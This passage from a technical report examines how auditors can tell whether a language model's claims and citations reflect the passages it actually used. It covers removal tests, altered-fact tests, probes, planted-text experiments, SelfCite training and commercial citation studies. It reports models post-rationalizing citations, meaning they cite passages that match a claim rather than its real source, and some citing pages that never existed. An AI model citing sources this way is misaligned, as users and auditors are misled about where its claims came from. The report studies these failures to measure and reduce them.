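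For each question, three small open models compare the actual action with a version without the part being asked about. They use gradients to find the earlier messages that most affect this difference, giving extra weight to messages related to the question. If the three disagree on the source, another language model chooses among their top candidates. The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions and ran their main test on 1,041 questions about agents powered by GPT-4.1. The system identified the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model that read the whole record.

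Liu and colleagues state that these traces describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish causes inside the agent's model. In their tests on agents with open models, some of the small models found the labelled sources better than the model that had taken the action, even though they were worse at predicting its actions. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model finds the right evidence, not how well it finds what influenced the agent.

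Some providers hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary of it. In the worked example, an auditor who could not see the reasoning sentence would have only the direct shares, 0.05 for the regulation and 0.15 for the leaflet, and would rank the leaflet first. A summary could help show which documents the model considered, but the model wrote the claim with the original reasoning in its context, not the summary. A summary such as "I checked the time limits" would omit the figure that the model may have copied from its reasoning into the claim.

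An outside auditor can still measure the total effect without seeing the reasoning, by running the same model many times with and without certain passages and counting how often the claim appears. If the claim appears in 90% of answers with the passages and 10% without them, a few dozen runs are plenty. To distinguish 90% from 88%, the auditor would need about 3,800 runs with the passages and as many without, by the usual statistical standards.

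Such a count shows what the model tends to do, but not how it arrived at a particular answer. The original answer may have followed an unusual line of reasoning that new runs rarely repeat. To trace that answer, an auditor would need the reasoning the model wrote at the time. The auditor would therefore depend on the provider to have kept that reasoning, and either to disclose it or to run the tests itself.

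## Claims the model could have made without the passage

An experimenter can delete passages and discard the model's reasoning, but cannot delete what the model learned in training. Suppose the department has removed the old leaflet from the index, so that only the regulation in passage A gives the figure, and the assistant answers "90 days" with a probability of 0.95. If the model did not learn the rule in training, deleting passage A might cut that probability to 0.05, a drop of 2.94 in the log-probability. If it did, the probability might fall only to 0.90, a drop of 0.05 in the log-probability. Deleting passage E, which gives the opening hours, would also produce a drop near zero. A low removal score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it contains an answer the model had already learned.

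Repeated passages cause a similar problem, but the experimenter can solve this by deleting every copy. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out, and it matters most for well-known public facts, which are common in official guidance. In a programming example from Trinh and colleagues, a manual correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a library, but the model may have already learned this, so the passage gets a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

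A low score doesn't show that the model answered from memory either. It may have taken the figure from passage A and would have relied on memory only if the passage had been missing.

### Adding knowledge and measuring again

Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by comparing attribution scores before and after fine-tuning models (training them further). Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages are from a collection of texts used in the fine-tuning, and three are from a collection left out of it. The researchers chose them by using a search program to find ten candidates in each collection and having the language model GPT-4o rate their relevance. GPT-4o then joined the six passages, in random order, into one continuous document.

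The fine-tuning clearly added knowledge. Without any passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers then applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM to these two models and Qwen3 32B, using four new metrics:

- The base-model context attribution score uses the model before fine-tuning. It measures how much of the accuracy gained from the full context the top-ranked passages recover on their own, and how much of it disappears without them. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares.
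- Cross-model context attribution consistency compares the ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with more weight on the top ranks.
- The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of the two metrics above, so a method can't do well by ranking passages badly but consistently.
- Source separation precision is the share of passages that a method assigns to the correct source, context or training. It covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without passages and the original model does not.

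The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed poorly:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Identical rankings would score 1 and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so AttriBoT and TracLLM were barely above chance on the two smaller models. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because ContextCite's scores can vary from run to run. The paper doesn't report how well two runs on the same model agree.

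TracLLM was best at finding passages that mattered for accuracy, with the highest base-model score in seven of nine comparisons. On Qwen3 32B, its top three passages alone recovered the whole accuracy gain, but deleting them removed only 44% of it, which suggests that the other three passages often contained the same information. Its attribution preservation scores were still below 0.5 because its rankings changed so much.

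No method could separate the two sources. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and random guessing would score 0.50.

### Whether a changed ranking is an error

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a stable ranking, because a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes if the model also knows the fact. That depends on what "contributes" means, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues take to be influence. On that reading, if the fine-tuned model would give the same answer with or without a passage, the passage's causal effect has fallen, and a method that gave it the same score as before fine-tuning would be wrong.

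Trinh and colleagues instead judge a passage by whether its content helps the model answer correctly. They call this the knowledge level, as opposed to the effect of the text itself. This is a reasonable aim, but it is closer to support than to influence. They also write that an attribution score depends on both the context and the model, which implies that a score can legitimately change when the model does. A fairer test for error would compare each method's scores with the effects of actually removing passages from the fine-tuned model's context. If the scores matched those effects, the new ranking would be correct, even if it differed greatly from the old one.

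Rankings are also unreliable when all the effects are tiny. If the model knows the answer, deleting any one of the six passages might lower the log-probability by less than 0.05, and the order of the passages could depend on incidental details of wording. An auditor would learn more from the size of the scores than from their order. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted towards lower values, as expected if the models depended less on the passages.

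The failure to separate sources is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. The methods give each passage a score but no source label, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that turn scores into labels. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage counted as a context source if it had at least one sixth of the total score, and as a training source otherwise. The correct label depended only on which collection the passage came from. But the fine-tuned model could answer the test questions without any passages, so deleting a passage should have had little effect even if it came from the unseen collection, and even a perfect measurement of influence could not have recovered the labels. The result does show that a low score is no evidence that a passage's content was in the training data.

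### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

Trinh and colleagues used fine-tuning because developers rarely disclose what data they used in pretraining, the much larger first round of training. Knowledge added by fine-tuning might behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, with 40,000 varied synthetic documents for each. The model often applied these facts in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them, and its internal states resembled those for true statements. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable.

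This is encouraging for WMDP-Cyber++, since its cybersecurity facts are plausible. But Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were important to their success, so the result may not carry over to other training material. The WMDP-Cyber++ paper also describes the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training set. If the models were trained directly on those answers, their high accuracy without passages would overstate how well they had learned the passages' content. The original models also scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they could already answer some of the questions. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the study with other kinds of fine-tuning.

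Another approach is to keep the model from learning the facts during pretraining. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The resulting models performed close to chance on factual questions without context, but did better than otherwise identical models at answering from supplied text. With such a model, recall would be a much less likely explanation for a low removal score. But the researchers left numbers and dates in the text, so a model could still learn that official deadlines are often 90 days and guess one correctly. The models had at most three billion parameters, and the method can't be used to explain an answer that an ordinary model has already given.

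### Asking the question with no context

An auditor can check for prior knowledge directly:

1. Remove all the passages and any mention of the figure in the user's messages.
2. Ask the original question many times, in several wordings.
3. Count how often the model gives the original figure.
4. Ask the same question about an invented benefit, to find out how often the model guesses that figure.

If the model reliably gives 90 days for the real benefit but not for the invented one, it could have made the claim from memory. It may not have done so in the original answer, because a context can change how a model behaves. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues gave six models a passage along with questions they could already answer. The models disregarded the learned answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or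 not the passage was relevant.

If the model never gives the figure, that is good evidence, but not proof, that something in the context supplied it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They also trained a classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' internal states. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities did, by a relative margin of 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

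A model may therefore hold a fact that it fails to state when asked. In the benefits example, passage D explains late claims without giving a figure, but it might still prompt the model to recall the 90-day limit. The no-context test would then wrongly suggest that the figure came from passage A.

Dates sometimes show that a model can't have learned a claim in training. If the government first announced the 90-day limit after the model's training data ended, the model could only have guessed it without the passage.

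### Changing the fact in the passage

In the altered-fact test, which Abbas and colleagues used on numbers, an auditor would change "90 days" to "45 days" everywhere in the context and see which figure the model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes a similar prompt, which states that Paris is the capital of Italy. The researchers classify the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" as context knowledge if it is "Italy", learned knowledge if it is "France", and undefined if it is anything else.

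These labels describe the answer to the altered prompt. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that such tests confuse where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a conflict. In the original context, the regulation and the model's memory agreed, so the model had no conflict to resolve.

An assistant might take "90" from memory but follow documents that contradict what it learned. It would then switch to 45 days, and the test would wrongly attribute its original claim to the regulation. Another assistant might read "90" in the regulation but distrust documents that contradict its memory. It would still answer 90 days, and the test would wrongly attribute its original claim to memory.

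The first kind of behaviour is common in recent models. Jeripity Venkata asked five models questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and gave them a false sentence that contradicted the correct answer to each. The table shows how often three of the models followed the false sentence. The first two rows are based on about 450 questions and the last two on 100.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
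|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence and question only | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Model had already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

Some of this compliance is unsurprising because the models did not know all the answers beforehand. But they followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time even for the most popular third of the subjects. If the assistant behaves the same way, it will switch to 45 days whether or not it originally took "90" from the regulation. An instruction to ignore training data, such as the one GDS gives its chatbot, would make the switch even more likely.

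The choice of false fact also affects the result. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory and ignore a passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. A change to 45 days would therefore be more likely to override the model's memory than a change to 45 years.

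The rest of an edited passage also affects whether a model follows it. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies. In one, which swapped names in existing passages, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent new passages, models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to traces of the original answer left after the swap. An auditor who changed "90 days" but left "three months" elsewhere in the regulation could create the same problem.

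The altered-fact test is better for predicting what will happen if the rule changes. If the assistant still says "90 days" after the auditor has changed every copy of the figure, users may keep getting the old limit after a real update. The department would need to know that regardless of where the original claim came from.

### Reading the source from internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. It can examine an answer without changing the context, but its training requires examples with a known source. Brink and colleagues created these with a procedure called AttriWiki:

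1. Take passages from Wikipedia and choose up to three names from each.
2. Use three kinds of prompt to test whether the model can supply each name from memory.
3. If it can, delete every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
4. If it can't, leave the name in the passage and delete a different one, so that missing text does not reveal the category.
5. Have the model complete a sentence that calls for the name, and record its internal states as it writes the first token.
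6. Train the probe to tell recalled names from names that the model read in the passage.

The main version combines the layers of the model and applies a linear formula:

P(memory) = σ(w · Σ αₗhₗ + b)

Here hₗ is the list of numbers at layer l, and αₗ is the weight of that layer. The function σ converts the result to a probability, and training determines α, w and b.

The researchers built 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for some tests and macro-F1 (the average of the two categories' F1 scores) for others.

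| Test | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| New AttriWiki examples, at the first token of the answer | 0.91 to 0.92 | Macro-F1 |
| New AttriWiki examples, at the last token of the name | 0.94 to 0.96 | Macro-F1 |
| Classifiers that see only the text | 0.65 to 0.68 | Macro-F1 |
| Questions from two other datasets | 0.92 to above 0.99 | Accuracy |
| Prompts that contradict the model's knowledge | 0.77 to 0.81 | Macro-F1 |
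| Known answer inserted into an unrelated passage | 0.72 | Accuracy |

The probe clearly detects more than the wording of the passages. Its high accuracy on other datasets is less impressive, because one dataset always supplied a passage containing the answer and the other supplied no passage. A probe that only detected whether the answer was in the context would have done well on both. Brink and colleagues checked for simpler shortcuts by pairing known facts with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of those answers to memory. But when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.72, and the accuracy of a more complex version fell to 0.54, close to chance.

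This weakness affects the most important result here, that the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when the model knew the answer and a relevant passage also contained it. If those attributions are right, models usually read a fact from the passage even when they know it, and a passage that the model used will often have a low removal score. But the probe's training examples included no such cases. The answer was visible in every "context" example and missing from every "memory" example. A probe that responds partly to whether the answer is visible could produce the same 87.1%.

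Brink and colleagues open their paper with the Air Canada case, which they describe as a chatbot wrongly promising a customer 90 days to claim a reduced fare. There is no evidence that their probe works on that claim, because their procedure for choosing names excluded quantities, specific dates and other numbers. The probe also did badly on some subjects that were rare in its training data, scoring between 0.37 and 0.63 on facts about companies.

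A working probe would add little computation to each answer, since it uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Preparing the data for one more model took $2.33 in fees and about ten hours on one graphics processor. But the operator has to train a separate probe for each model, and the probe does not identify which passage the model used. If the probe indicates that a claim came from the model's memory, tracing the claim further is difficult. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that tracing a prediction to stored knowledge through training examples and through individual neurons gave different explanations.

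### What each test permits for the 90-day claim

With the leaflet back in the index, passages A and B both give the figure. The table relies on the auditor having found every copy of the figure in the context.

| Test and result | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting A and B together makes the claim unlikely | The claim depended on A or B | Which of the two the model used |
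| Deleting A and B together changes little | The model could have made the claim without them | Whether it read the figure there anyway |
| With no passages, the model reliably gives 90 days | The model knew or could guess the figure | Whether it relied on memory in the original answer |
| With no passages, the model never gives 90 days | The context probably supplied the figure | Whether a passage only prompted the model to recall it |
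| After a change to 45 days, the model gives 45 | The answer follows the passages when they change | Where the original "90" came from |
| After a change to 45 days, the model still gives 90 | Memory can override the passages | Whether it produced the original "90" |
| A probe points to the context | The internal state resembles those of answers read from a passage | Whether the probe works for numbers, and which passage the model used |

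The strongest evidence that the figure came from the passages is a large drop after deleting A and B together, combined with the model failing to give the figure when it has no passages. An auditor could then report that the figure very probably came from A or B. If the model reliably gives 90 days without any passages, none of these tests can show where the original figure came from. In that case, the auditor can report that the regulation supports the claim and that the model could have made it without the passages, but should record the source as undetermined.

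## Whether a model's own citations name the passages it used

When a model could have made a claim from memory, outside tests often can't show where the claim came from. Many assistants name a source in the answer itself. If the benefits assistant writes "You must claim within 90 days [A]", most readers will assume the figure came from passage A. The citation needs no extra runs of the model, but its value as evidence that the passage influenced the answer depends on how the system produced the citation.

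### How systems produce citations

Some systems choose citations only after the answer is written. In the simplest design that Wallat and colleagues describe, the model answers from memory and a search program then looks for pages that agree with the answer. Those pages were never in the model's context, so they could have influenced the answer only through training. In another design, the model reads retrieved passages and writes an answer without citations, and a second search then looks for support. That search can return a passage that the model never received.

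Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of citation unfaithful by design. A search run after the answer is written may still happen to pick the passage the model used, because that passage also matches the answer. But the search compares finished texts, so its choice gives no information about how the model wrote the answer.

Many systems instead have the model write citations as part of its answer. Even then, the citation usually comes after the claim. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, write the order as

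claim: rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁)

citation: eᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where C is the context, Q the question, rᵢ a statement and eᵢ the list of sentences cited for it. When the model chooses eᵢ, the finished claim is already part of its input. It can therefore pick a passage by matching it to the claim, much as a separate search program would. LoDIT scores the documents while the model is still writing, but its training targets also reflect support.

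Van Dort and Heuss found signs that answering and citing are partly separate processes. In the model they studied, the internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether a citation followed. When they amplified by 20% the components that favour citing, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the correctness of the answers. They did not trace how the model produced the answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

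The presence of a citation is also weak evidence that the model used the cited passage. In their altered-fact test, Abbas and colleagues replaced a figure in the passages with a false one. The four models with at least three billion parameters cited a source for 187 of the 199 claims that kept the original figure (94%) and for 1,336 of the 1,402 claims that gave the new figure (95%). None of the 187 citations could support its claim, because the edit had removed the original figure from every passage. In unedited documents, many of the same citations would have appeared to support their claims.

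### The planted-text test

Wallat and colleagues designed a test for post-rationalization, which occurs when a model produces a claim first and then cites a passage that appears to match. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where the claim came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context should not change it.

In 2024, the researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used questions from real users and documents from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again.

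| Document that received the phrase | Cases in which the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The highest figure, 57%, is the share of altered documents that the model cited in a test designed to induce unfaithful citations. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The percentages also leave out reruns in which the phrase did not reappear in the answer. For random documents, this reduced the number of cases from 1,344 to 936, and the 116 citations of altered documents are 12% of the smaller number but 9% of the larger. The researchers also reported no comparison run without the added phrase. Their result is good evidence that one model's citations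 could follow copied words, but it doesn't show how common post-rationalization is in normal use.

### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, which appeared in September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five retrieved passages per question:

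1. The model answers, ending every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program selects the four consecutive words of a cited sentence that contain the most characters.
3. It adds those words to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The passage that the sentence did cite stays in the context.
4. The model answers again, always choosing the most probable token so that chance plays no part.
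5. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

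This happened with 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and together have 145 moved citations among 1,123 claims (13%). RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study can't separate the effects of those two differences. The rate on one collection of documents therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

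Khan and Bhuyan subtract a control from each rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added)

In the main test, the control must be zero. The program chose a passage that the original claim did not cite, and removing the four words restores the original prompt, which produces the original answer.

Another version of the test shows why the control matters. The program added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. Without the added words, the rate was 100%, because the program had selected only passages that the answer already cited. With the added words, the rate was 79% to 90%. Subtracting the control rate gives a negative effect, between −10 and −21 percentage points. Without the control, the high raw rates would look like extreme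 post-rationalization, although they came entirely from how the program selected passages.

A stricter check that counted only the sentence the words came from showed a positive effect of 11 to 20 points in the same cases. Wallat and colleagues also describe checking the citation for the same statement, so the selection problem may not explain their 55%.

Another version replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question before adding the words. The control result could not be known in advance, because the model might cite the new passage even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan found that it did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

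Abbas and colleagues found a comparable flaw in their own test. They first changed figures in each passage's text but not in its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Correcting this lowered the share of claims that kept the original figure from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Across the six models, the corrected shares ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%.

This range resembles Khan and Bhuyan's, but the studies don't confirm each other. Abbas and colleagues count answers that don't adopt a changed fact, while Khan and Bhuyan count citations that follow copied words. Abbas and colleagues' rate also depends on how implausible the false fact is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years.

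### Agents trained to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to search makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how often a citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

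| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher. This is unsurprising, since an agent loses no reward for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right.

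The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The data are therefore consistent with a fall from 14% to 8%, so the paper's statement that training leaves citation faithfulness "exactly where they found it" is too strong.

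The results may also not hold when the agents run their own searches, as they were trained to do. Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but left the agents in unfamiliar conditions. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model, and its rates cover only the questions it answered.

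*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these agents while they searched. A language model judged whether the reasoning written after each search made proper use of what the search had found. The best version tested, a ReSearch model, passed this check 58.6% of the time on HotpotQA. Adding a reward for reasoning consistent with the search results raised the score by about 14% over a comparable Search-R1 model. The judge only compares texts, so the score doesn't measure whether the evidence influenced the answer or whether the final citation is faithful.

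### Interpreting a moved citation

A moved citation shows that the choice of citation is sensitive to wording, but the model may still have used the passage it cited in the first run. In the Joker example, only the citation changed, and the model may have read the actor's name in the article about Ledger both times. The findings of van Dort and Heuss suggest that a citation can change without any change in how the model produces the answer.

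The new citation may even follow Khan and Bhuyan's instructions, which were to use only the numbered passages and give one citation per sentence. Once the altered passage contains the words of the claim, two passages may appear to support it, and the model can cite only one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this interpretation but did not check by hand how often it applies. They always added the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could explain some of the changes in citation.

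The test would be more informative if the planted words left out the fact that the claim depends on. For example, the four consecutive words with the most characters in "You must claim within 90 days" are "You must claim within". If an auditor added them to passage E, which lists opening hours, and the assistant then cited E, the citation would be clearly wrong because E still contains no deadline. Citing E would be easier to defend if the auditor had added "claim within 90 days" instead.

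An auditor can also combine planting with removal. After the citation has moved to the altered passage, the auditor deletes the original passage and scores the claim again. If the claim becomes much less likely, the original passage was still influencing it even though the model cited the altered one, which is direct evidence of an unfaithful citation. If the score changes little, the model could have relied on the planted words, another passage or memory.

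A citation that stays in place also doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage. A model that recalls the 90-day limit from training and then picks the passage closest in meaning would cite the regulation in both runs. It would pass the planted-text test even though all its citations were post-rationalized. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of unfaithful citations.

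### Training citations with removal tests

SelfCite tries to improve citations by rewarding those that pass removal tests. The model reads a context divided into numbered sentences and lists the relevant numbers after each statement. Chuang and colleagues then compute two quantities for the set of cited sentences E:

necessity = log p(claim | C) − log p(claim | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(claim | E) − log p(claim | C)

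Necessity is high if the claim becomes unlikely without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if the claim stays likely when the context contains nothing else. The reward is their sum, in which the probability under the full context cancels out:

reward = log p(claim | E) − log p(claim | C without E)

The simplest way to use the reward is to have the model write ten candidate citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. Removing duplicates leaves about five candidates on average. The researchers also trained the model on 2,000 pairs of responses that differed only in their citations, so that it learned to write the better citations directly.

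They started from LongCite-8B, a model other researchers had trained to cite, and tested it on questions about long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement.

| Method | Citation F1 | Average length of a citation, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 | 93 |
| After training | 77.9 | 106 |
| After training, best of ten candidates | 79.1 | 95 |
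| ContextCite with 256 removals, on Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 101 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 | 89 |

The 5.3-point gain is substantial for a model of this size, and training left the correctness of the answers almost unchanged. Longer citations explain part of the gain. When Chuang and colleagues capped the length of the candidate citations to bring the average close to the starting model's, about half of the best-of-ten gain on HotpotQA remained.

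These scores measure support, so they show that removal tests can help a model find sentences that back its claims. They don't show that the chosen sentences influenced those claims more than the old ones did. For the same reason, ContextCite's lower score doesn't mean it is worse at measuring influence.

### What the reward inherits from removal tests

The earlier example with passages A and B shows how repeated facts affect the reward. The claim's probability is 0.90 with both passages and 0.10 with neither. With only one, it is 0.88 if either passage suffices and 0.10 if the model needs both. The example assumes that the other passages have no effect.

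| Citation | Reward if either passage suffices | Reward if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| All five passages | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| E alone | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| No citation | −2.20 | −2.20 |

If either passage is enough on its own, citing only the regulation is a good citation, but its reward is zero. Citing the withdrawn leaflet as well raises the reward to 2.20. An auditor might welcome both citations because they reveal both possible sources, but a member of the public would see an outdated document presented as authority. The reward is also the same whether the passages repeat each other or the model needs them together.

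The two parts of the reward, necessity and sufficiency, do distinguish the case where either passage suffices from the case where both are needed. For a citation of A alone, they are 0.02 and −0.02 in the first case, and 2.20 and −2.20 in the second. Their sum is zero in both cases, so an auditor who uses them should report them separately.

The reward is the same for citing all five passages as for citing the two that matter, so it does not penalize unnecessary citations. To compensate, Chuang and colleagues normally exclude candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, and before training they add nearby sentences to the worse citation in a pair if it is shorter than the better one. Without the added sentences, the average citation grew to 153 tokens, and the HotpotQA score fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the starting model's 64.1. Training on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000 also produced longer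 and worse citations. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which lets the model drift from its data, but the missing penalty may have contributed.

The model's prior knowledge causes a more serious problem. Suppose the leaflet is gone and the model knows the rule, so the claim has a probability of 0.95 with the regulation and 0.90 without it. Citing the regulation gets a reward of 0.05, and citing nothing gets −0.05. The reward is therefore higher for the citation even if the model wrote the figure from memory. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should then name itself as the source or leave the citation out. For such claims, training on this reward could encourage post-rationalization.

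Abbas and colleagues tested whether necessity and sufficiency can distinguish claims that came from the context from claims that came from memory. Averaged over six models, necessity scored 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers used their own implementation and labelled the claims with the altered-fact test, so they did not test SelfCite's citations directly. But the results suggest that SelfCite's reward contains little information about whether a claim came from memory.

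Like the basic removal test, the reward keeps the model's earlier statements in place, so the citation for a figure the model has already written may receive little reward.

Khan and Bhuyan propose a different training signal that penalizes the model whenever a citation follows planted words. This would target the fault they measured, but a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore fragments at the end of a passage. It could still answer from memory and cite whichever passage matched best.

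### Citations in commercial assistants

Several studies from 2026 measure how often commercial assistants cite sources, whether the cited pages exist and whether those pages support the claims. They do not measure how much the cited pages influenced the answers.

Products differ greatly in how much they cite. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. About 31% of ChatGPT's answers and 16% of Gemini's had no citation. The share of Perplexity's answers without one was 96%, which is so far from the others that it may reflect how the researchers collected the answers.

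*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares the pages that searches returned with the pages that the answers cited. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of its search results, Claude 19.9%, Grok 1.8% and DeepSeek 34.1%. These rates don't measure how many of the uncited results the assistants used, and ProvenAI's experiments suggest that uncited documents can affect an answer. Of the 168,510 pages that ChatGPT cited, 8,930 (5.3%) were not among the recorded search results. They may have come from a user's message or the model's memory, but an auditor with only the search results could not confirm that the model had access to them.

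Some cited pages probably never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses cited by ten commercial systems, most of them based on models from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real. The two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Most of the agents' failures came from Google's, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

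A page that never existed can't have influenced the model's answer, so these citations are unfaithful. The claims beside them may still come from real pages whose addresses the model garbled. Giving three newer models a tool for checking addresses reduced the share of broken links to below 1%. That makes the citations easier to check, but a working link is no evidence that the model used the page.

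Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these measurements of support in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten search models from five companies and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. A language model judged that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source. Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, so the true rates may differ.

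Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. Seo and colleagues suggest that models either ground a claim in the source or ignore the source entirely, but their data can't establish this. A model could take a claim from one page and cite another, or it could misread the page it cites. Either citation would count as unsupported, even though a misread page did influence the claim.

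Deep research systems add another difficulty because information passes through several agents before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced unsupported claims through three open systems. In the two that used stronger models, most errors at the end of the chain were wrong citations by the agent that coordinates the others. Agents earlier in the chain were more likely to invent facts. A planted-text test of such a system would have to rerun the whole chain, since the agent that writes the citation may have received only another agent's summary of the page.

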